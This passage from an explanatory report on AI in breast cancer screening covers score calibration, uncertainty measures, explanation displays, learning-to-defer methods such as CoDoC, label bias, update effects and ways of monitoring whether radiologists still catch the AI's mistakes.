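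When the AI flags nothing, the display should say "No region above the threshold" rather than "normal", because some unflagged cases have cancer. It could also show how many cancers the programme has found per 1,000 unflagged cases.

### Why a score is not a probability

Pesapane warns trainees that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. A score can rank women well by risk without matching how often they have cancer. For example, if a developer halved every score, the ranking would stay the same, but each score would correspond to a different cancer rate.

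*Calibration* is how closely the software's stated probabilities match how often cancer is found. If the software is well calibrated, about 5 in every 100 women given a 5% chance of cancer will have it, and the match will also hold at 1% or 20%.

The chance that a flagged woman has cancer also depends on how common cancer is among the women screened. Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The table shows its results for 10,000 women in ordinary screening, where 6 in 1,000 have cancer, and for an enriched test set, where half do.

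| | Ordinary screening | Half have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 60 | 5,000 |
| Flagged, with cancer | 48 | 4,000 |
| Flagged, without cancer | 497 | 250 |
| Chance of cancer if flagged | 48 of 545, or 8.8% | 4,000 of 4,250, or 94% |
| Not flagged, with cancer | 12 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged, without cancer | 9,443 | 4,750 |
| Chance of cancer if not flagged | 12 of 9,455, or 1.3 per 1,000 | 1,000 of 5,750, or 17% |

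The AI is equally accurate in both groups, but a flagged case has about a 9% chance of being cancer in one and 94% in the other. In the Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, where half the women had cancer, 261 of the 276 cases that the AI flagged (95%) were cancers. With the same sensitivity and specificity in ordinary screening, only about 10% of flagged cases would be cancers.

The general rule is easiest to write in odds, meaning the chance of cancer divided by the chance of no cancer:

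odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

odds after no flag = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

In this example, a flag multiplies the odds by 16, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by 0.21.

The second formula shows how much a missing mark should reassure a radiologist. Suppose she sees a faint shadow and judges the chance of cancer to be 10%. If the AI has not flagged the case, the chance falls to 2.3% under the formula. But the AI probably misses faint cancers more often than obvious ones. If it catches only half of the cancers that look like this, the chance is still 5.5%. The difference could change her decision, because the Dutch radiologists described earlier would find about three cancers for every 100 extra women they marked as abnormal, a rate between these two figures. An average for all unflagged women can therefore be too reassuring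 when the radiologist has already seen something suspicious.

### How to check calibration

A programme can check calibration using its own past cases, leaving out any the developer used for training. It groups women by the probability the software gave them, follows them until the next screening round, and compares the expected and actual numbers of cancers in each group.

If the software gives each of 10,000 women a 0.5% probability of having cancer, about 50 should have it. Chance alone could easily produce anything from 36 to 64. If 100 have cancer, the software is estimating these women's risk at about half its true level, and the programme should correct the probabilities before anyone sees them.

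Low probabilities are the hardest to check, so a programme needs data from far more women to check an AI's all-clears than to check its flags. Among 10,000 women each given a 0.05% chance of cancer, the programme should expect 5 cancers, but anywhere from 1 to 10 would be unsurprising.

Programmes must count interval cancers when they check the AI's probabilities against outcomes. If radiologists read low-scoring cases less carefully, they will find fewer cancers in them, and the low scores will look more accurate than they are. Programmes should also check the probabilities separately for women with dense breasts and for each make of mammography machine, because probabilities that are too high for one group and too low for another can look correct on average.

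### Uncertain because the image is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar

Even a well-calibrated probability does not show why the software is uncertain. The image itself may be ambiguous, for example because overlapping dense tissue looks like a small tumour. Statisticians call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, and training on more mammograms would not remove it. Or the image may be unlike the training data, perhaps because it comes from a new type of machine or shows an unusual surgical scar. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, and training on similar images could reduce it.

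The AI should show whether it is uncertain because the image is ambiguous or because it is unlike the images the software was trained on. A single "low confidence" label would not tell the radiologist which response is appropriate. If the image is ambiguous, she needs more information about the woman, such as earlier mammograms, another view or an ultrasound scan. If it is unlike the training images, she should ignore the AI's score, whether high or low, and read the case as she would without AI. The programme should also record the problem, because a run of such images from one clinic could mean that a machine or its settings have changed.

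Mammography researchers have made some progress in measuring uncertainty. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a study of 41,469 Dutch mammograms by Sarah Verboom and colleagues. Verboom explains that the software's probability of cancer is not always a good guide to its certainty, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Her team used a measure called *entropy*, calculated from the average probability for the most suspicious region:

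entropy = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty measure is highest, at 1, when p is 50%, and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. The AI ranked cases better when uncertainty was low, with an area under the curve of 0.96 for cases it classed as certain and 0.87 for the rest. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result, as we would expect if the measure picks up ambiguous images.

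Entropy also marked as uncertain two invasive cancers that the AI alone would not have recalled, but it classed one other missed cancer, a ductal carcinoma in situ, as a certain negative. Because entropy is calculated from the software's own probability of cancer, an unfamiliar image that gets a probability of 2% will look certain. Detecting such images takes a separate check, such as testing whether several independently trained networks disagree about them.

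Verboom's team used uncertainty to decide which cases to leave to radiologists, as Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) did in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. With this approach, called deferral, radiologists do not have to interpret a confidence value.

### Do confidence values and heat maps improve decisions?

Showing the AI's confidence helped radiologists a little in a small mammography experiment. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists to classify 200 suspicious masses, about half of them cancers, as benign or malignant. The radiologists first saw a *heat map*, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the AI's result, and then the AI's answer with its certainty as a percentage.

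| Help given | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Heat map | 75.3% |
| Heat map, AI's answer and certainty | 77.8% |

The heat map alone made no real difference, and 55% of the changes that radiologists made because of it were wrong. The full display raised accuracy by nearly three percentage points, or about six more correct answers per radiologist. Since the AI's answer and its certainty appeared together, the experiment cannot show how much the certainty added.

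The radiologists said a certainty of 70–80%, with a plausible heat map, led them to change their answers. But the percentage was only the network's score for its chosen answer. The researchers had also left out images unlike the training data, so the percentage gave no warning about unfamiliar ones. A percentage like this can persuade radiologists whether or not anyone has checked its calibration.

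In their review of AI advice across medicine, Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of displaying the AI's certainty. In one, displaying it improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain. This is a particular danger when the software tends to be overconfident.

A larger mammography experiment found no benefit from explanations. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists rated 15 mammograms with a simulated AI that was wrong about 8 of the 30 breasts. Some saw only its suggestions, some could also open a heat map, and others could open a heat map and a chart of factors such as the shape and margin of a mass. Their errors did not differ significantly between the groups. Overall, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong.

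The volunteers opened the heat maps in 83% of the cases that had one, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. Videos about the strengths or weaknesses of AI made no significant difference either. The experiment split its 92 volunteers into seven groups, so it could have missed small effects. More than half of the volunteers read fewer than ten mammograms a week. A senior radiologist drew the heat maps by hand, so the result is only weak evidence of how well AI-generated ones would reveal an AI's mistakes.

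### The disagreement over richer explanations

Many radiologists want fuller explanations from AI. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement from five radiology societies, argues that software is easier to understand and trust when it comes with information about how it reaches its decisions. The statement cites researchers who want written explanations alongside heat maps. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased trust in four of seven medical imaging studies.

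More trust is useful only when the advice is right. Pesapane warns that a heat map shows where the software found something suspicious, but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing. In Jackson and colleagues' review, 13 studies measured clinicians' performance. Five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. Explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice in three studies, but made them trust wrong advice less in two others.

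Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how easy it is to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer scans, reports findings consistent with this. Radiologists most trusted explanations that followed clinical reasoning, but these took more mental effort, while a simpler kind let them spot errors by checking individual lesions.

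In mammography, a heat map over a suspicious shadow adds little to the AI's claim that the shadow is suspicious. An earlier image of the same area, or a short note of what has changed, would give a radiologist or arbiter something to check. A fluent paragraph about why the mass looks malignant would be harder to check and could be as persuasive when wrong as when right.

Brady and colleagues suggest that software whose workings are hard to explain may need stronger evidence of performance, including tests at several centres and in ordinary clinical use. Developers should hold the AI's explanations to the same standard by testing whether radiologists who see them reject more of its wrong advice.

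## Training a model to defer and to catch what radiologists miss

Developers usually train a mammography AI to be as accurate as possible on its own. But a screening programme that also employs radiologists needs an AI that decides only the cases it can handle as well as they can, leaves them the rest, and finds cancers they overlook. Researchers have tested ways of dividing cases between AI and radiologists using real screening archives. The arguments about how to train an AI to catch cancers radiologists miss rest mostly on theory and on other kinds of data.

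### When the AI should clear a case alone

Suppose the AI estimates that a woman has cancer with probability p. A radiologist who reads her mammogram would catch cancer with sensitivity s and recall a healthy woman with probability f. A missed cancer carries a loss of M, a needless recall a loss of R, and the reading itself a loss of k.

If the AI clears the case alone, the expected cost is p·M. If the radiologist reads it, the expected cost is p·(1−s)·M + (1−p)·f·R + k. Clearing is cheaper when

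p·s·M < (1−p)·f·R + k

The left side is the harm the radiologist would prevent, and the right side is the harm and work the reading would add. If s = 0.75, f = 0.04, M = 100, R = 1 and k = 0.01, the rule becomes 75p < 0.04(1−p) + 0.01, so p must be below about 1 in 1,500. In a programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that is about a ninth of the average risk.

These costs are illustrative, because there is no established figure for how many needless recalls are as bad as one missed cancer. There is a little evidence on k. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that raising the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would take more radiologist time than replacing one of two readers would save. If so, one reading takes less than 2.3% of the radiologist time that a recall takes, so k = 0.01 is at least plausible.

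| Assumptions | AI may clear alone below |
|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 1,500 |
| A miss is twice as bad (M = 200) | 1 in 3,000 |
| Reading time costs nothing (k = 0) | 1 in 1,900 |
| The radiologist needlessly recalls only 1.2% | 1 in 3,400 |
| The radiologist catches only 40% of these cancers | 1 in 800 |

The last two rows matter most in practice. Radiologists recall fewer women when the images look harmless (about 1.2% of the cases labelled normal in PRAIM), and they probably miss more of the cancers the AI scores low. A programme therefore has to measure s and f on low-scoring cases, because averages for all women could mislead it in either direction.

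The same reasoning gives an upper limit, a probability of cancer above which the AI could recall a woman without a radiologist's reading. With the original numbers, this limit is about 3.7%. It is this low because the calculation assumes radiologists miss a quarter of cancers even in very suspicious cases. If they caught 95% of the cancers in those cases, the limit would be about 16%.

### The rule when one person always reads

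If a radiologist reads every case, the AI only has to decide whether a second person should read it too. By then the first reader has cleared the woman, which multiplies her odds of cancer by (1−s)/(1−f), or about 0.26. Call her new probability p′. The second person would catch a share t of the cancers that the first missed and would add needless recalls at a rate g, after arbitration. The programme can skip the second human reading when

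p′·t·M < (1−p′)·g·R + k

If t is one-third, roughly what the Dutch second readers described earlier achieved, and g is 0.01, then p′ must be below about 1 in 1,670. That corresponds to an AI probability of about 1 in 435 before anyone has read the case. So the AI could safely take over the second reading at more than three times the risk at which it could clear a woman alone.

The answer depends on how independent the second human reader is of the first. If their misses were unrelated, the second reader would catch about 70% of what the first missed, and the limit would tighten to about 1 in 910. An AI should replace fewer of the second reader's readings when that reader catches more of the first reader's misses.

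### Cases the AI cannot read

The AI has to defer when it cannot process a case. This happened with roughly a tenth of cases in London and Aberdeen, sometimes because of implants. The AI adds no information about these women, so the best estimate of p is the programme's average of 1 in 167. That is well above both limits, so two people should read each case.

The software must therefore report when it has not read a case. If a failed analysis appeared as a low score or a screen without marks, the woman could lose a reader because of a technical fault.

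The AI should also defer on images from equipment on which nobody has tested it. In the German data that Leibig and colleagues used, 12.3% of the mammograms came from less common makes of machine. The researchers left these out of the evaluation, so their results don't show how well the AI reads such images. Forced deferrals reduce the amount of work the AI saves. If an AI can decide 60% of the cases it reads but must defer on a tenth of all cases without reading them, it will decide 54% overall.

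### Learning from data when to defer

Nobody can write down s and f for every kind of mammogram. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods in which a model uses past cases to estimate where people do better than it does.

An older approach, rejection learning, gives the model a fixed penalty each time it declines to answer, so it declines whenever its confidence is low. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the loss from the human's decision on that case. They give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under rejection learning, it would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

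Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together. A classifier h gives the diagnosis, and a rejector r decides who answers. For an image x with true diagnosis y and a recorded human decision m, training aims to minimise the average of

- the cost of h(x) when r keeps the case;
- the cost of m when r defers it.

If all mistakes count equally, the best policy is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the model. The method can also weight mistakes unequally, which screening needs because a model that called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds a fixed penalty for consulting the expert, which serves the same purpose as k.

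A computer cannot easily minimise this average directly, because small changes to the model usually leave every yes-or-no decision the same. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to add "defer" as an extra possible answer and minimise a smoother quantity:

−log P(correct diagnosis) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer)

Training always raises the probability of the correct diagnosis, and it raises the probability of deferring only on cases the human got right.

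Training the two functions together helps most when a model is too simple to learn everything. In one simulation, the human was reliable on one group of cases. A model trained separately was fitted to both groups and did badly. A jointly trained model mainly fit the other group, where the human was less reliable, and the combined accuracy of human and model was 6.4 percentage points higher.

### Why it needs human records, and what happens when readers change

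The method requires a person's decision on each training case, as well as the true diagnosis. Double-reading archives are unusually well suited to this because they can hold two human opinions on every mammogram. But human misses are rare. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and a reader misses a quarter of the cancers, 100,000 mammograms contain only about 150 of that reader's misses. Where human records are scarce, a second model can learn to predict human errors on cases with no recorded human decision. Mozannar and Sontag tried this on small photographs of animals and vehicles and reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for a method that simply compared the model's confidence with the human's.

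Both papers treat the human reader's performance as fixed, but radiologists' performance varies. Suppose the readers in a training archive caught 90% of one kind of cancer, so the AI learned to leave that kind to people. If a new team catches only 60%, it will miss 80 of every 200 such cancers instead of 20, and the AI will still defer them. The AI may also be poor at detecting that kind of cancer, because its training put little weight on cases it deferred. Even the same radiologists may read differently once the AI handles the easy cases.

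Madras and colleagues suggest learning from many people at once, because people tend to share some errors. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the problem of experts who vary. For screening, it seems safest to train on a large group of readers and recheck the deferral rule whenever the group changes substantially.

None of this early evidence comes from mammograms. Madras and colleagues used partly simulated data. Mozannar and Sontag used photographs, tweets and chest X-rays, and simulated the experts for the X-rays.

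### Deferral tested on screening archives

Three studies have tested simpler forms of deferral on real mammograms. Leibig and colleagues ran one in Germany in 2022. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a Google system that learns when to trust an existing AI's score. Sarah Verboom's team used the Dutch archive described earlier. All three studies simulated the result from past decisions, so no radiologist worked alongside the AI.

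| | German study | CoDoC | Dutch study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 82,851 | 25,856 | About 20,700 |
| Compared with | One radiologist | Two readers and arbitration | Two readers and arbitration |
| Work saved | 63% of cases correctly cleared by AI | 66% of readings | 38% of cases decided by AI |
| Cancers found | Sensitivity 89.8%, up from 87.2% | Sensitivity 68.3%, up from 67.6% | 6.6 per 1,000, against 6.7 |
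| False alarms or recalls | Specificity 94.3%, up from 93.4% | Specificity 96.9%, up from 96.1% | 23.7 recalls per 1,000, against 23.9 |

The sensitivities are not comparable because CoDoC's test counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, while the German test counted only cancers that double reading had found.

In Germany, Leibig and colleagues developed their AI on an archive of 1.2 million mammograms. The AI classified a mammogram as confidently normal if its score fell below a lower threshold, and as confidently suspicious if it rose above an upper one. For scores in between, the radiologist's original decision stood. Alone, the AI was worse than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%. It still improved the combined result because it decided only the cases outside the two thresholds, where it was more accurate than the radiologists.

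The test left out interval cancers, so the AI's score could not fall when it confidently cleared a cancer that both radiologists had missed, or rise when it caught one. The test also compared the AI with a single radiologist, a fairly easy standard in a country that uses two. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the same company's later software was used in PRAIM.

CoDoC leaves the AI unchanged, as regulators often require, and learns only which of its scores to trust. For each past case, it needs the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, and it defers to the clinicians at scores where they do better. A setting controls how much weight sensitivity gets relative to specificity.

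When the data contain few cancers, many different thresholds fit past cases equally well. CoDoC smooths the estimates to choose among them. This helped on a small American data set, but on the large British one a simple search for two thresholds worked almost as well. A screening programme with a large archive may not need a more complex method.

The journal version, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023), reports 25% fewer false positives than British double reading, but the specificities in the earlier version imply a reduction of about 20%. Another setting raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0% but lowered specificity from 96.1% to 95.1%. Dvijotham and colleagues call that specificity non-inferior because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. That margin is far too generous for screening, because the one-point fall already means about a quarter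 more false alarms, and a five-point fall would more than double them.

They also suggest that CoDoC with a single reader could outperform double reading while using 15% of one reader's time. But at the setting that matches this workload, its sensitivity was 64.4%, so it found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers in the test than double reading did.

The evidence on new readers is more encouraging. CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every British reader whose decisions it had not learned from. Its rule for when to defer uses only the AI's score, so it probably depends less on individual readers' habits than a rule learned from whole images.

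Deferral cannot always help. In a separate test on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems. For the two strongest, the researchers found almost no improvement even when they trained CoDoC on the test cases. Google DeepMind (2023) describes CoDoC's tests as "hypothetical medical settings".

Verboom's team let the AI decide a case alone only when its uncertainty was below a set threshold. The AI then recalled the woman if its estimated probability of cancer was above a second threshold, and cleared her otherwise. Two radiologists read the uncertain cases, whatever the probability of cancer. The team chose both thresholds on half of the archive and tested them on the other half.

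*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* compared eight measures of uncertainty, some of which required running the network many times with parts of it switched off at random. Three of them kept detection and recalls level, and the best was entropy, the measure described earlier. If the AI had decided every case at the same detection rate, it would have recalled 52.8 women per 1,000, more than twice as many as the radiologists.

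A more conventional scheme, in which the AI only cleared low-scoring cases, would have left 91.1% of examinations to radiologists instead of 61.9%. Uncertainty may not explain all of this difference. Entropy is lowest when the probability is very low or very high, so the Dutch scheme resembles the two German thresholds. The Dutch scheme also let the AI recall women, which the conventional scheme did not.

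The AI would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. RSNA quotes Verboom as saying that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and that it may be more acceptable for people to check the AI's recalls. These checks would add little work, because recalls are few. The archive came from one screening unit with one make of machine, and the study did not measure reading time. Uncertain cases could well take longer to read, so the reduction in reading time may be less than 38%.

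Sossavi and colleagues found similar results when they pooled studies in which AI sorted the cases, including several that let it clear some and recall others. Recalls fell by 11%, detection did not change significantly, and the number of first and second readings fell by 44% to 70%. In the Danish study among them, two radiologists still read the cases with middle scores. Detection was 6.81 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 6.91 without, and recalls fell from 2.53% to 2.06%.

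### Why dividing cases can beat sharing them

All three schemes assign each case either to the AI or to people. An alternative is to show radiologists the AI's result and let them combine it with their own judgement. A radiologist who did this perfectly could never do worse with the AI's result than without it.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether radiologists do. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists.

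The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their assessments about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. It improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

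The researchers traced the poor results to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. The second error can make a radiologist overestimate the chance of cancer. Suppose she sees a shadow on a mammogram and puts the chance of cancer at 10%. The AI flags the case, and its flags are on average 16 times as common in women with cancer as in women without. If she multiplies her odds by 16, her estimate rises to 64%. But the AI may have flagged the case because of the same shadow. If it flags 90% of such shadows when they are cancer and 60% when they are harmless, her estimate should rise only to about 14%.

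The finding that radiologists underuse AI can be consistent with the mammography experiments in which they accepted its mistakes. A radiologist who always shifts their judgement only partway towards the AI's will shift too little when the AI is clearly right and will still be misled when it is wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless training can correct these errors. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion from an experiment on fact-checking. The best policy was to automate the cases on which the AI was confident, and showing people its predictions on the rest added almost nothing.

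Neither experiment involved screening or a second reader, and neither measured missed cancers. They support hiding the AI's result from radiologists while they form an opinion. They support removing people from a case altogether less strongly, because if the AI decides alone, nobody can notice its confident mistakes. The rule for skipping only the second human reading keeps most of the benefit of dividing the work while ensuring that a person still looks at every woman's images.

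### Labels that do not copy the radiologists

However cases are divided between an AI and radiologists, the AI is useful as a second opinion only if its training lets it correctly disagree with them. The first choice in designing that training is what to use as the label, the answer treated as correct for each mammogram.

The easiest label to collect is whether radiologists recalled the woman. An AI trained on it learns to imitate them, including their false alarms, and to treat the cancers they missed as normal. With such labels, an AI trained on the London data would learn to ignore about half of the cancers, because the original screening had not found them.

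Biopsy results correct radiologists' false alarms, but they exist only for women who were recalled. To include the cancers radiologists missed, developers must also follow women who were not recalled. Leibig and colleagues took their cancer labels from biopsies and required at least 24 months of clear follow-up for normal cases. But their archive contained no interval cancers, so the AI never trained on a cancer that both readers had missed.

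Follow-up labels can also mislead, because a cancer that a woman finds two years after her mammogram may not have been visible on it. Training an AI to detect that cancer in the mammogram could teach it to flag meaningless patterns. Experts can review the images and mark the cancers that were visible. They should do this without seeing any AI output, or the current AI will influence the labels used to train the next one.

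### Giving more weight to what people miss

*A Narrative Review of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that AI is consistently less accurate on interval cancers than on those found at screening. Some interval cancers are harder to see, and models also have fewer of them to learn from. In a training set like MASAI's control arm, they would make up 26% of the cancers. Counting each one three times would raise their share of the training signal to 52%.

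Giving extra weight during training to cancers that radiologists miss is likely to cause more false alarms and may make the AI somewhat worse at detecting ordinary cancers. It also makes the AI's probabilities too high, so developers must recalibrate them before using them in a deferral rule.

Besides interval cancers, an archive contains cancers that one radiologist flagged and the other missed. In Norway, these made up 23% of the cancers found at screening, according to *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*. Each is a confirmed, visible cancer that a trained person overlooked, which makes it an excellent training case.

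Developers can build this into the objective. Imagine 100 cancers, of which a radiologist catches 75, and two possible AI models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Catches of the 75 she catches | 70 | 55 |
| Catches of the 25 she misses | 10 | 15 |
| Total alone | 80 | 70 |
| Caught by at least one of the pair | 85 | 90 |

Ordinary training selects model A, though model B works better with a radiologist. Mozannar and Sontag's method includes a number, α, that reduces the weight of cases the human got right. In the two-group simulation, the best α was zero, which ignored those cases.

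A weight of zero would be reckless in screening, because model B depends on a radiologist who catches the cancers it misses. It would be the worse choice if she left or stopped looking carefully. Its lead would also shrink from five cancers to about one if arbiters accepted only a quarter of the flags on cancers she had missed, as they did with the later cancers in London. A moderate weight on human misses, with a minimum standard for the AI's accuracy alone, seems more sensible. The case for it is theoretical, since none of the three archive studies trained a model this way.

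Training on pairs of mammograms from successive screens would let an AI learn which changes matter. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations, describes a system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists without using earlier images, so there is room to improve.

But earlier images could also make the AI more likely to miss the cancers that people miss. Arbiters in London sometimes dismissed a cancer because it had barely changed since the previous screen, and an AI that learned to discount unchanged findings might do the same. Developers should test the AI separately on slow-growing cancers, and could keep a second score based only on the current images.

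### When the AI helps to write its own labels

Leibig and colleagues point out that an AI in use could keep improving by training on new mammograms. This is difficult because radiologists will have read many of them with the AI's help.

Suppose an AI regularly leaves a certain kind of faint cancer unmarked. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the typical reader caught 71% of such cancers alone and 39% with the software. If 100 women with such cancers attend screening, 61 will get a normal result when the reader uses the software, compared with 29 when the reader works alone. If the developer trains the next version before these cancers are found, its training data will include 61 cancers labelled as normal. The new version will then rate such images as even less suspicious, and radiologists may find even fewer of the cancers.

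Longer follow-up corrects many of these labels, but it takes years, and the same AI may help to read the women's next mammograms.

The AI's influence also distorts the records of radiologists' decisions. If radiologists follow the AI, they appear to add little on the cases it gets wrong, and a deferral rule trained on those records will send them fewer cases. With the costs used earlier, a radiologist sensitivity of 71% lets the AI clear women alone below a risk of about 1 in 1,420. At 39%, the limit rises to about 1 in 780, so the AI would take over more cases because its own influence had lowered the radiologists' measured sensitivity.

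A programme should record which version of the AI was in use, what it displayed and what each reader decided before seeing the AI's output, so that developers can learn how well radiologists perform from unaided readings only. Developers should also wait for follow-up before treating an unflagged case as normal, especially if the AI helped to clear it.

### Updates that improve the AI and weaken the pair

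A new version of the AI can be more accurate than the old one and still leave more cancers undetected once radiologists have read the same scans. Suppose the old version misses 20 of 100 cancers, mostly distortions, where tissue looks pulled out of shape. Radiologists have learned to search for these, so they catch 14 of the 20, and 6 go undetected. The new version misses only 16, but these are mostly small masses, which radiologists have come to leave to the AI. They catch 6 of the 16, and 10 go undetected. The AI's sensitivity has risen from 80% to 84%, but the combined sensitivity of the AI and radiologists has fallen from 94% to 90%.

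Hiding the AI's output during the first reading reduces this risk but does not remove it, because radiologists learn at arbitration what the AI tends to find. The overlap between human and AI misses can also grow without any change in radiologists' habits, because the new version of the AI misses cancers that people find hard.

Average accuracy cannot reveal either problem. Before an update, the developer should run both versions on the same stored mammograms and list the cancers that the old version caught and the new one misses. The most important are those that radiologists also missed when reading alone. If there are many of these, the developer can retrain the model with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, though this gives up some of the average improvement.

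The programme must also reset its thresholds when the AI is updated, because the same score may correspond to a different risk in the new version. A deferral system such as CoDoC would need retuning for the same reason. Before the update goes live, radiologists need to know which kinds of cancer the new version finds less often than the old one, so they can change where they look.

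## Testing and monitoring whether radiologists still judge for themselves

A centre can check the accuracy of its AI and of the radiologists who use it every year without noticing that the radiologists no longer catch the AI's mistakes. Imagine two centres that each screen 20,000 women a year, of whom 6 in 1,000 have cancer. Both use the same AI for decision support, and at each centre it marks 102 of the 120 cancers and misses 18.

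| Cancers found by radiologists | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Among those the AI marked | 90 of 102 | 97 of 102 |
| Among those the AI missed | 11 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Total | 101 of 120 | 101 of 120 |

At both centres the AI's sensitivity is 85% and the radiologists' is 84%. But radiologists catch 61% of the AI's misses at centre A and only 22% at centre B. This difference matters most when the AI gets worse. If a new X-ray machine doubled the AI's misses to 36, and radiologists kept catching the same shares, centre A would find 96 cancers and centre B 88.

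### Three measures of independent judgement

The most direct measure is radiologists' accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong, meaning the share of its missed cancers that they find and the share of its false flags that they dismiss. These cases tend to be hard for people too, so low accuracy does not prove that the AI influenced anyone. It has to be compared with radiologists' accuracy on similar cases without AI. In the NHS eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, the share of cancers found fell from 71% to 39%. The fall was the worrying result, because 39% alone could have meant only that the cancers were faint.

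A second measure is how often radiologists change their answer to match the AI's, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. This requires recording their opinion before they see the AI's output. *Helpful switching* is the share of their wrong first answers that they correct when the AI is right. *Harmful switching* is the share of their right first answers that they abandon when the AI is wrong.

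The rate at which radiologists accept the AI's right advice has to be measured separately from the rate at which they accept its wrong advice. Suppose two radiologists each disagree with the AI 90 times, and the AI is right in 60 of those cases. The first accepts 40% of its advice, right or wrong, which changes 24 answers for the better and 12 for the worse. The second accepts 55% of the right advice and 10% of the wrong, which changes 33 answers for the better and 3 for the worse. Both change 36 answers, but the first has a net gain of 12 correct answers and the second a net gain of 30.

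Switching rates can still miss a problem if radiologists make a less careful first reading because they expect help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which this seems to have happened, as detection fell significantly when readers expected AI support. A programme therefore also needs to measure radiologists' unaided accuracy before the AI arrives, since that baseline can't be measured later, and again after months of use.

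### What a year of screening can show

At the imagined centre, radiologists can be tested on only 18 cancers a year that the AI misses. If they find 11, their true detection rate for such cancers could plausibly be anything from 39% to 80%. To have a good chance of confirming a fall from 60% to 45%, the centre would need about 170 such cancers before the change and 170 after it, which means more than nine years of screening in each period. Even a fall as large as the one in Taib's experiment would take nearly two years of screening before the change and again after it to confirm.

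In practice it would take longer, because cancers that both the AI and the radiologist miss are found only later, and some of the 18 may not have been visible. The 18 would also be spread over several readers. At the NHS minimum of 5,000 mammograms per reader, a centre where one person reads each case can have at most four readers. With four, each would come across four or five of these cancers.

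False flags are far more common. An AI that flags 5% of healthy women would produce about 1,000 a year at this centre, so a manager could soon tell if radiologists were accepting more of them. The manager would learn little from this about missed cancers.

Pooling data from thirty centres of this size would give 540 AI-missed cancers a year, enough to detect the 15-point fall within about a year of follow-up, provided all the centres used the same version of the software. Comparisons between groups of women also need large numbers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing an AI's accuracy in any one group takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. They equate this with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the detection rate in their own data it would take about 20,000 to 26,000.

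### Planting mistakes the AI really made

A programme can get more evidence from each AI mistake by showing it to many radiologists. It runs the current software on old mammograms with known outcomes, picks out the cancers the AI misses and the healthy women it flags, and mixes them with cases the AI gets right. Radiologists then read the set with the AI's real output on screen. Real mistakes are better than invented ones, which the software might never make. Invented mistakes can also reveal to radiologists that they are being tested, as happened with one radiologist in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier.

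Such a test has the usual weaknesses of an enriched test set: the decisions have no consequences, and the AI fails unusually often. Small sets like Taib's also give unstable results, and adding radiologists only partly helps because they all read the same cases.

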